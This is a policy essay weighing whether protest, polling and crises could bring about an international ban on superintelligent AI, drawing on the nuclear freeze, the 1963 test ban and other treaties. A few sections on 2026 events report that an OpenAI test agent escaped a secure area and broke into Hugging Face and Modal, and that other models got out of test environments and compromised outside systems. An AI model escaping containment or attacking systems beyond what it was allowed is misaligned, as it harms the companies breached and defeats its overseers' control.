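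The demand for a nuclear freeze was short enough to print on a ballot paper. In November 1980, 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on it approved it. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it also won in 30 of the 33 communities there that chose Ronald Reagan for president that day. The organisers wanted to keep these voters' support, so they put their national office in St. Louis, far from the peace groups of the East Coast.

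The nuclear freeze campaign gained many of its supporters because of Reagan's first year in office. He planned to raise defence spending from $162 billion to $343 billion in five years while cutting 83 social programmes during a recession, and he spoke publicly about a limited nuclear war in Europe. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York for a freeze, the largest political demonstration in US history at that time. That autumn the proposal was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of the electorate. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the localities. According to the University of Notre Dame's count, more than 18 million people voted, 60 per cent of them in favour.

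Congress was harder to win. In August 1982 the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 for a milder alternative to a freeze, backed by Reagan, after the White House had called or written to nearly every wavering member, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November*. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149. But it was not binding, and Reagan's supporters had added a clause that would end any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time, NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported. That October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside a freeze amendment, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*. Maar thinks politicians used the Freeze's popularity to get elected and then weakened its proposal.

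The White House responded with its own campaign. Robert McFarlane, who later became national security adviser, told officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies to make at least four public appearances each within 30 days. Reagan said foreign agents had helped to start the movement, a claim the FBI did not support. His staff also looked for issues that would divide the movement. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, quotes advisers who wanted to talk to Catholics about abortion because their bishops had endorsed the Freeze. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, which gave worried voters an alternative to the Freeze.

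Election results can't show how much public pressure a leader felt if the leader has already responded to it. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72 per cent for a nuclear freeze. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate in 1984, supported it, but Reagan beat him in 49 of the 50 states. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* reports that Richard Wirthlin, one of Reagan's strategists, recalled fear of nuclear war as "a huge vulnerability" and thought Mondale was within reach that summer. Reagan had called for a world without nuclear weapons in January, and in September he received the Soviet foreign minister at the White House. He may have won partly because he had given frightened voters less reason to oppose him.

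### Did it change Reagan's policy?

The two superpowers never negotiated a freeze, but in December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, gives public pressure much of the credit.

Wittner first cites Reagan's language. In April 1982, weeks after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Wittner also cites funding for the new MX missile. The administration wanted 200 missiles and got funds for 50, and senators made their support conditional on serious arms talks. McFarlane told Wittner that to get the money, "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name". Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, also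 credit the movement with Congress's refusal in December 1982 to pay for immediate production of the MX. They wrote that no modern president had previously lost a vote on a major weapons programme.

The INF Treaty originated mostly in Europe. NATO planned to install American missiles in Western Europe from late 1983, to counter Soviet ones, and huge crowds protested. In November 1981, when the Freeze had hardly reached American national politics, Reagan offered the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. An American official joked to a European activist that the idea came from the protesters' banners. Richard Perle, who devised the proposal, expected Moscow to refuse, which would let NATO install the missiles and blame the Soviet Union. Moscow refused, and the missiles arrived on schedule.

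Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In February 1987 he agreed to discuss these missiles separately from SDI, removing a link that had blocked a deal. He told colleagues that the step would respond to public opinion around the world. Perle had designed the old offer to be rejected, but George Shultz, the American secretary of state, thought that withdrawing it at that point would be "political dynamite", and it became the basis of a treaty.

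The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf credits the Freeze with the smaller role of forcing Reagan's government to start talks on strategic weapons earlier than it wanted. The government had planned to modernise its own weapons first, according to Knopf's *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018). Protest had little influence over the terms once talks were under way, but it could matter again at ratification. Knopf took part in the Freeze as a student, so he might have been expected to claim more for it. He also tested the idea statistically in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998) and found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War. There were few such decisions, though, and international tension can produce both protests and talks, so the effect of protest is hard to isolate.

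Sceptics point out that the military build-up continued. Peterson thinks Wittner overlooks how little the Freeze influenced policy in Reagan's second term, when the INF Treaty was made. *Economic pressures and the INF Treaty*, by the disarmament group NuclearBan.US, goes further and claims that American nuclear policy did not change at all between 1981 and 1984. That claim is too strong, given the cuts to the MX missile, but the movement did collapse soon after Reagan's re-election, three years before the treaty.

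Others credit American strength, as George Bush did in 1992 when he said, "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked." The INF Treaty offers concrete support for this argument, because the missiles that protesters had tried to stop gave NATO something to trade. If the protesters had won in 1983, Moscow would have had less reason to destroy its own missiles.

The historian Melvyn Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, considers Gorbachev the most important person in ending the Cold War and doubts that the American military build-up was decisive. Gorbachev said he did not fear SDI, and his closest aide thought the build-up had perhaps played no role. Leffler acknowledges that many Soviet officials said the opposite. He calls Reagan a minor but indispensable partner, whose real wish to abolish nuclear weapons reassured Gorbachev. Knopf (2004), in *Did Reagan Win the Cold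 War?*, argues that the build-up helped to discredit the Soviet belief that history was on Moscow's side, but also contributed to a dangerous war scare in 1983. In his view, a peaceful ending also required popular campaigns, Gorbachev and American flexibility.

Protest probably had its clearest effect on when talks began and how Reagan spoke. Its effect on the INF Treaty depended on Gorbachev, whom Soviet voters had not elected, but Western activists reached him through international peace groups. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to trace how scientists and doctors in these groups influenced Soviet arms policy. A campaign to get China to limit AI may likewise depend more on scientists whom Chinese officials trust than on protests in London or San Francisco.

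### What research on protest has found

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because people protest when opinion is already moving. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing counties that had been equally likely to get rain on 15 April 2009, when the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held rallies across the country. Rain kept people at home in some places for reasons unrelated to their politics. Where it stayed dry, more people marched, the local movement grew stronger and Republicans did better in the 2010 elections. The estimates imply seven to fourteen extra Republican votes for each extra protester. Members of Congress from districts with larger rallies also voted more conservatively.

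The Tea Party had a sympathetic television network and a major party ready to adopt its cause. AI campaigners have neither, so each marcher will probably have less effect.

Protesters' tactics also affect how people vote. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that the Democratic vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in counties close to nonviolent protests. He also used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests in April 1968. They moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election, though the wide range shows how uncertain such estimates are.

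*The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which people read about protests with different tactics. They supported a movement less if its members blocked a road or damaged property. But a disruptive group may help a moderate one. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in 2022 with 2,772 participants, who read about the animal rights or climate movements. People supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a group with radical tactics, because the moderates then looked more reasonable. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

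These experiments measured what people felt minutes after reading a short text. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) instead studied a real protest, surveying the same people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, which had not taken part, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to be the ones who warmed to Friends of the Earth. The change is small, and the study had no unaffected group for comparison because everyone in the country could have heard about the protest.

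Messages to politicians are easier to test, because researchers can randomly choose who receives them. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole did this in Michigan for *Call Your Legislator* (2015). Legislators whose constituents phoned them about an anti-bullying bill were about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. That is a large effect for a tactic that takes little effort, but few people had strong feelings against the bill, and state legislators receive far less mail than a president does.

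ControlAI also encourages people to write to their representatives, but these messages led to few of its British signatures. Letters helped Friends of the Earth's climate campaign far more, perhaps because many more people wrote.

### Protests against AI

PauseAI has protested since 2023, and its marches have grown from a very low base.

| Date | Place and organiser | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | London, PauseAI | About 20 |
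| Summer 2025 | London, PauseAI | A few dozen |
| February 2026 | London, PauseAI and Pull the Plug | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the day, by an organiser's count |
| November 2026 | London, PauseAI UK | Hundreds |
| 5 December 2026 | London, Pull the Plug | Hundreds |

The 2024 event was one of several that PauseAI held around the world before a summit in Seoul, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* describes the February march as the largest AI protest Britain had seen. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reports that more than 200 people joined a march in San Francisco led by the activist Michael Trazzi, whose group wants an international agreement, including China, to halt the training of more powerful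 models. This demand, like the Freeze's, is addressed to both rivals at once.

Even by the organisers' count, the February event drew about one person for every 2,000 who came to New York in June 1982. The Freeze reached that size little more than two years after Forsberg published her *Call*, whereas PauseAI is over three years old. The Freeze could work through thousands of churches, unions and town meetings, while PauseAI has instead recruited some expert support. Berliner Zeitung reports that more than 150 German professors signed its appeal for red lines and binding safety standards.

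Pull the Plug is trying to build a wider base of support. A former film-industry story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion set it up in late 2025. Amnesty International, Good Law Project and Black Lives Matter UK supported its December march, and opponents of data centres came from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff, according to Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). But the marchers asked for "people-led regulation", and Pull the Plug mainly proposes that citizens' assemblies with legal force decide how companies develop AI. A British government could grant both demands without proposing a treaty.

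PauseAI's leaders said in 2024 that they were not considering sit-ins or encampments. Another group, Stop AI, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested some of its members. If the research on climate and animal rights applies here, such blockades could reduce support for Stop AI and make PauseAI look more moderate. That depends on the public being able to tell the groups apart, which may be difficult because their names are similar to each other and to that of a third group, Stop the AI Race.

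### What the polls measure

Most people in Britain and the United States say in polls that they want AI regulated. Campaign groups commissioned some of the most quoted polls. The Future of Life Institute released one alongside the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, and ControlAI paid the polling company YouGov for another. Among the other pollsters, the Pew Research Center is independent of the campaigns, while Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that was founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI.

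| Sponsor | Sample | What people chose between or judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 5,023 American adults, June 2025 | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned, more excited or equally both | 50% more concerned than excited |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 American adults, spring 2025 | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
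| ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | Outlawing AI that is smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 American adults, autumn 2025 | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

The Gallup result is the strongest evidence that Americans would accept slower progress, because the question included the trade-off and the sponsor had no obvious reason to want that answer. The Future of Life Institute's figures are consistent with it, but the institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated them. Only 5 per cent of respondents supported the current unregulated development, and Hardin reports that Tegmark concluded from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure counts everyone who was unsure, and everyone who wanted companies to build superintelligence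 under better rules, as an opponent of the race.

These four polls also came before the security incidents of summer 2026, so concern may have grown since. A larger problem for treaty campaigners is that none of the pollsters asked whether people supported an agreement with China, or whether they would still want limits if China rejected them. Pollsters in the 1980s did ask about a freeze by both superpowers, which was what the campaign wanted. Even then, support was shallower than it looked. In a *Newsweek* poll in early 1982, 60 per cent favoured a freeze, but 43 per cent had not heard of the campaign for one.

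Polls that measure only agreement can't show whether an issue would change people's votes. The day after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Some politicians evidently see an advantage in the issue. But voters had many reasons to turn against the president's party, and the result does not show how many were thinking about AI.

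### Data centres on the ballot

The best evidence that AI as an issue can affect how people vote comes from local ballots held on the same day as the midterm elections. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 measures on data centres in ten states, and that voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

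Opponents of data centres complained mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and air pollution. A developer could address most of these complaints by paying for its own power, using less water or building somewhere else. The White House has already asked companies, utilities and governors to sign a pledge to protect household bills, and Donald Trump ordered data centres to pay local communities an energy dividend. If these measures work, the opposition could shrink while AI models keep improving.

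If a town refuses a data centre, the developer may build it in another state or country. Residents would count that as a success, but it changes nothing for someone who fears superintelligence, and a move to a country with weaker rules makes matters worse. Many refusals could slow the industry by making computing power scarcer, but they would slow American companies without limiting Chinese ones, which is the outcome treaty campaigners say they want to avoid.

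Pull the Plug is recruiting residents who have just fought a technology company over their water supply, because they may be willing to listen to a wider argument about AI. A government could try to separate these residents from other opponents of AI by offering them cheaper electricity, much as Reagan's advisers tried to separate Catholics from the nuclear Freeze campaign by offering them agreement on abortion.

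The measures of 1982 and 2026 also differed in subject. In 1982, people voted on whether the United States should seek an agreement with its main rival, so a yes vote supported the Freeze campaign's actual demand. The data-centre measures were about restricting construction nearby, and someone who voted for those restrictions could support a treaty on AI, oppose one, or never have heard of the idea.

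## Timing: accidents, crises and bans made in advance

Wide public support gives a government no particular reason to act this year rather than next, but an accident or crisis sometimes does. The standard account of how this happens comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon describes three processes that run largely independently. People come to see a condition as a problem government should deal with. Specialists work out proposals, often for years before anyone in power takes an interest. Politics changes with elections, new ministers and shifts in public mood. A proposal has a real chance only when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment coincide, which Kingdon calls a policy window.

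Policy windows close quickly because officials decide that they have dealt with the problem, try and fail, or move to other jobs. There is seldom time to write a proposal from scratch, so a window mostly helps people whose proposals are already written. Kingdon found that a focusing event can open a window but rarely does so alone, and that it usually has to confirm a worry people already had. He was studying a single government, whereas a treaty needs a favourable moment in several governments at once.

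Waiting for an event can make a technology harder to change. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, companies had sold CFCs for about 40 years before anyone suspected a danger to the ozone layer.

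Governments have occasionally avoided the dilemma by banning something in advance. They prohibited blinding lasers based on a medical forecast, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbade nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed one there. Governments agreed to these bans without needing a disaster first, but the leading powers could give up both weapons with little loss. Collingridge himself advised governments to keep decisions easy to reverse, rather than always act early, so that a mistake in either direction would do less harm.

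### The 1963 test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its force was 15 megatons, two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Radioactive fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), radiation certainly played a role in the death of one crew member. Within weeks the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

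Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the American Atomic Energy Commission denied that these harmed anyone's health. But the share of Americans who supported a test ban rose from 20 per cent in 1954 to 63 per cent in 1957. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling petitioned the UN for an agreement to stop the tests. Oregon State University, which holds Pauling's papers, lists 9,234 other scientists as signatories.

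The campaign's best-known evidence came from children's teeth. Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive element that the body treats like calcium. It fell on pasture, passed into cows' milk and settled in the bones and teeth of children who drank it. At the end of 1958, a committee of scientists and residents in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure how much children had absorbed. The US Public Health Service gave the project several large grants in 1959. The project's laboratory did not start running until 1961, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia, but by then volunteers under the physician Louise Reiss were cataloguing tens of thousands of teeth a year.

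The baby tooth survey probably did more to win support for a test ban treaty than to persuade President Kennedy to seek one. Kennedy had supported a ban since 1956, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Week's *Louise Reiss, 1920–2011* nevertheless calls Reiss the doctor who inspired the ban, and recounts that Kennedy telephoned her home in 1961 after she had published in *Science*. The most striking result, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, is that St. Louis children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. That result came too late for the negotiations, because the children born in 1963 lost their milk teeth years afterward. Earlier results did reach Kennedy's science adviser, and a doctor from the project presented findings to the Senate when it considered the treaty.

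Negotiations had begun in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and the three nuclear powers suspended testing while they talked. The main obstacle was that an underground explosion can look like an earthquake, and the two sides could not agree on how often to let foreign inspectors visit a suspicious site. They came close to a deal in the spring of 1960, but then the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane two weeks before a summit. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. By then a Gallup poll had found Americans in favour of testing by two to one, so the public support of 1957 had not lasted.

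A smaller agreement was available throughout these years. Fallout from a test in the air drifts abroad, so other countries can detect the test without sending inspectors. In 1959, 1961 and 1962, the United States suggested a ban that left out underground tests. The United Kingdom and United States' *Draft treaty* (1962) has nearly the same title as the treaty that governments signed a year later. According to the records of the ENDC, an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, the American delegate preferred a full ban but offered to sign the partial one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused the offer.

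In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Kennedy had worried mainly about Soviet military superiority before the crisis, and worried more about nuclear war itself afterwards. He and Khrushchev began writing to each other privately about a test ban.

Even this did not lead directly to a treaty. In April 1963 Khrushchev withdrew an earlier offer of three inspections a year, and he rejected a partial ban until late that spring. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and anti-nuclear campaigner, carried messages between him and Kennedy. On 10 June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Both governments also wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. According to the Arms Control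 Association's *Five Decades Since JFK's Call for a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and was especially worried about China.

The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in only 12 days. They signed it on 5 August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis began, and it entered into force that October. The treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground unless radioactive debris crosses a border.

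The crisis gave two leaders an urgent reason to agree on something, although it had nothing to do with fallout and did not settle the argument over inspections. By then, campaigners had made fallout a health issue that any parent could understand, and had made testing in the open more politically damaging. Kennedy used their theme when he announced the agreement, speaking of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones", according to PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*. Diplomats had supplied the text, having learned from several years of failure which part of a ban both sides could accept.

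The partial treaty also reduced the pressure on governments, because without fallout in milk, campaigners lost the issue that had brought them most of their supporters. The treaty's preamble, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, commits the parties to keep negotiating until all tests stop "for all time". But underground testing became routine, and governments did not agree on a full ban until 1996.

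### How long other treaties took

| Starting point | Treaty | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, September 1986 | 5 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Just under 10 months |
| Ozone hole paper, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 2 years 4 months |
| ICBL launch, October 1992 | Mine Ban Treaty, September 1997 | 4 years 11 months |
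| Castle Bravo, March 1954 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 9 years 5 months |
| Stop Killer Robots launch, April 2013 | None by December 2026 | 13 years 8 months so far |

Governments agreed on the Chernobyl convention quickly, partly because it required so little of them. When the reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. The convention requires a state to tell others promptly about an accident whose radiation could cross a border, but not to run safer reactors. Governments adopted a treaty on reactor safety only in 1994.

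The negotiators also had a text to start from, because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985, following the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Government experts turned the guidelines into a treaty in about four weeks in the summer of 1986. Only three states had to accept the convention for it to take effect, so it was in force a month after it opened for signature.

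The length of an interval depends heavily on its starting point. The Montreal Protocol took 13 years, counting from Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper. The table lists the test ban twice, with a different starting point each time. A campaigner in 1961 could not have known that the shorter interval was about to begin.

A more serious problem is that the table lists only accidents and discoveries that led to treaties, and many others did not. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding requirement to upgrade reactors, but in 2015 the parties to the 1994 treaty settled for a non-binding declaration. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The American government had rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons that July, and in December it tried to end the negotiations. In November 2018, a Chinese scientist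 announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Within four months, leading researchers called for a worldwide moratorium, but governments did not negotiate one.

Each of these events had the world's attention, and people had concrete proposals to offer. After Fukushima and the anthrax letters, American opposition helped prevent a binding text. A crisis may do little to help campaigners if the government they need to persuade draws a different lesson from it.

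### From the summer's incidents to the autumn's proposals

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). The public did not yet know whose agent it was. One of the first political uses of the breach was to argue for looser rules. David Sacks complained that safety restrictions disadvantaged American models against Chinese ones, ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026) reported.

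The argument changed about a week later, when OpenAI said that an agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked Hugging Face. A few days later, Reuters revealed that the same agent had also targeted another company, Modal, as Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July. In August OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating on its own scale, according to Bilge's ControlAI article *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026).

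In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune (2026), this might be the first AI warning to become truly mainstream, and the Hugging Face breach may have made people more willing to listen. Kingdon would expect a focusing event to work this way, with a second alarm confirming the first.

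Governments and campaigners then produced a run of proposals, but much of what looks like a response was already under way.

| Step in 2026 | Already under way before 16 July | What the incidents added |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders proposes banning superintelligence, 3 September | The demand, which tens of thousands of people had signed in October 2025 | An example, which Sanders cited |
| Sobel's bill in Parliament, 8 September | ControlAI's briefings and MPs' calls for a ban | More attention from the press and MPs |
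| UN scientific panel's warning, 21 September | The panel itself, created in 2025 | Evidence that safeguards were failing |
| Call for Control, 21 September | No published draft | A reason to act, which the text mentions |
| Scientists' letter on containment, 13 October | No published draft | The subject of the letter |
| Review conference on autonomous weapons, November | The date and twelve years of talks | Little, since the talks concerned weapons |

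Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) confirms that Sanders referred to the attack. But Miotti's *The AI Ban We Need* (2025) had argued for a prohibition the previous November, citing the recovery of the ozone layer as a precedent. By mid-June RUSI, a British defence think tank, had published a commentary proposing that Britain ban superintelligence and then build a coalition of states to ban it globally. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed slowing development to delay superintelligence until 2040, a week before the breach became public.

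Coxon's warning also came too late to have played any part in producing Sobel's bill. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* puts the warning three days before the letter in which more than 70 parliamentarians backed the bill. ControlAI published that letter on 11 September, so the warning came on about the day Sobel introduced the bill, and an MP has to reserve time for a bill in advance. Coxon may have helped to collect signatures for the letter.

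The incidents most clearly changed who asked for action and what they asked for. Heads of government joined a discussion that had consisted mainly of campaigners, scientists and companies, and incident reporting and secure testing moved up the list of demands. The October letter followed several cases in which models got out of poorly isolated test environments and compromised outside systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

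By September, then, AI was a recognised problem, and there were a great many proposals for dealing with it. But political conditions in Washington were unfavourable, and Trump rejected any international scheme during the same UN week. Even the Future of Life Institute's statement that week concentrated on national measures that need no treaty. Aguirre asked every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt the most dangerous research and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market.

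### Waiting for a clearer warning

There is a reasonable case for waiting to seek a treaty. The Hugging Face breach was alarming, but in July the company found no sign that the intruder had altered its public models, and LeCun and others regard such incidents as failures of engineering. A treaty based on this evidence might restrict the wrong thing. A weak treaty could also satisfy governments for years, as the partial test ban did. This summer's events did not persuade the United States and China, but a clearer warning might, and it would show governments what to prohibit.

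Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that no realistic understanding of the technology supports the fear of AI rising up and wiping out humanity. It also argues that a ban could deprive people of useful tools, since the same models that might help someone design a virus could help others develop vaccines quickly. It recommends instead that governments set standards and build independent expertise to test the more powerful systems.

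Miotti thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction, and on that view the unmistakable warning might come too late for anyone to use. His second argument does not depend on extinction. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in June, before the breach, he wrote that governments can monitor advanced AI today because it requires scarce chips and data centres that satellites can see. As algorithms improve and chips become smaller, advanced AI could need so few resources within a few years that monitoring becomes impossible. This is a variant of the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments that delay lose their means of control.

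How much time that leaves is uncertain. The leading developers still train their models in visible, ever larger data centres. If the opportunity lasts only a few years, a treaty that takes as long as treaties usually do would also miss it.

Miotti answers that things can move very quickly once governments understand the danger, and he cites the 70 parliamentarians. But ControlAI had been meeting British politicians for two years by then, and the government still rejected the bill. The episode is better evidence for preparing early than for how fast an unprepared government would move.

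A clearer warning may not favour restraint either. Sacks, LeCun and Sanders drew three different lessons from this summer's incidents. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, frightened Americans demanded that their country catch up, Congress spent heavily on science and education, and the arms race sped up. A demonstration of dangerous AI by a rival could have the same effect. But Sputnik also helped to start talks on restraining the arms race. It led Eisenhower to strengthen his panel of science advisers, which Burr and Montford credit with important arguments for limiting nuclear tests.

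### Steps that take months

In the autumn Geoffrey Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, responded that superintelligence was arriving and that the next year would be very important.

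The six earlier treaties took between 5 and 13 years from the start of their campaigns. The same range, counted from the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, would put a treaty between 2030 and 2038. Developers will have replaced today's models many times by then, so a text based on current systems could be out of date before it took effect.

However, most of those years went into building support. Once governments wanted a treaty, they wrote the landmine ban in under a year and finished the one on cluster munitions 15 months after their first meeting in Oslo. Campaigners who expect a sudden opportunity can save time by having a text ready, as the nuclear agency did before Chernobyl. Truby similarly proposes in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* that governments prepare for an AI emergency by agreeing in advance, with UN backing, on warning signs, the point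 at which a crisis begins, measures for shutting systems down and a single channel for communication.

The quickest form of restraint is a voluntary pause, which needs no treaty. In 1958 the nuclear powers stopped testing by announcing that they would, and the pause lasted almost three years. Ending it was just as easy, and American scientists later concluded that Soviet laboratories had probably kept preparing new tests throughout. A country that paused large training runs would likewise worry that a rival's laboratories were continuing their research, and it would find a secret training run harder to detect than an explosion in the atmosphere.

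A framework agreement would be more durable. Governments would first accept a short treaty with general duties, then add protocols with firm limits later. They did this for the ozone layer, where the Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna framework by two and a half years. An AI framework could begin with duties that many governments have already endorsed in principle, such as reporting serious incidents. Its members could also agree to apply it provisionally before it enters into force, as the Chernobyl convention allowed.

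A framework convention leaves the hardest dispute to later protocols, where it can remain unresolved for years. Governments adopted a framework convention on climate change in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, with its first binding cuts, in 1997. Kyoto took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. An AI framework could at least set a date and a forum for negotiating its first protocol. The parties to the 1963 test ban set neither for negotiating limits on underground tests. A deadline would make delay more embarrassing, but it could not make a reluctant government agree to limits.

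## When the leading powers refuse to join

The landmine campaign won its treaty without the United States, Russia or China, and the treaty could still achieve a lot. More than 50 countries had produced anti-personnel mines and many more kept stocks of them, so most new members had stocks or production to give up. The largest armies had also come to rely less on mines.

Frontier AI is different in both respects. The United States and China host around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity. In 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models, compared with 13 from all other countries combined, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. Washington treats the technology as vital. Donald Trump wrote in September, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. A hundred other countries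 could ratify a ban on superintelligence without stopping any of the training runs that campaigners fear most.

Campaigners reply that a treaty can also affect states that have the technology and refuse to join. It may attach a stigma to using the technology, and banks and suppliers may stop dealing with the companies that make it. Members can also close their markets to products that break the treaty's rules. The 2017 ban on nuclear weapons shows how much stigma and financial pressure have affected determined holdouts, and an agreement on genetically modified crops shows what importers can achieve.

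### A ban written by countries without the bomb

Australian doctors launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in Melbourne in 2007, with the landmine campaign as their model. At first they wanted a detailed convention that the nuclear-armed states would help to negotiate. Those states showed no interest, and by about 2012 ICAN had settled on a simpler goal, a ban that other countries could write without them. Beatrice Fihn, who then ran ICAN, argued in The Harvard Gazette's *One win against weapons could fuel another* that it was better to mobilise the other states to reject the weapons than to wait for the worst states to lead.

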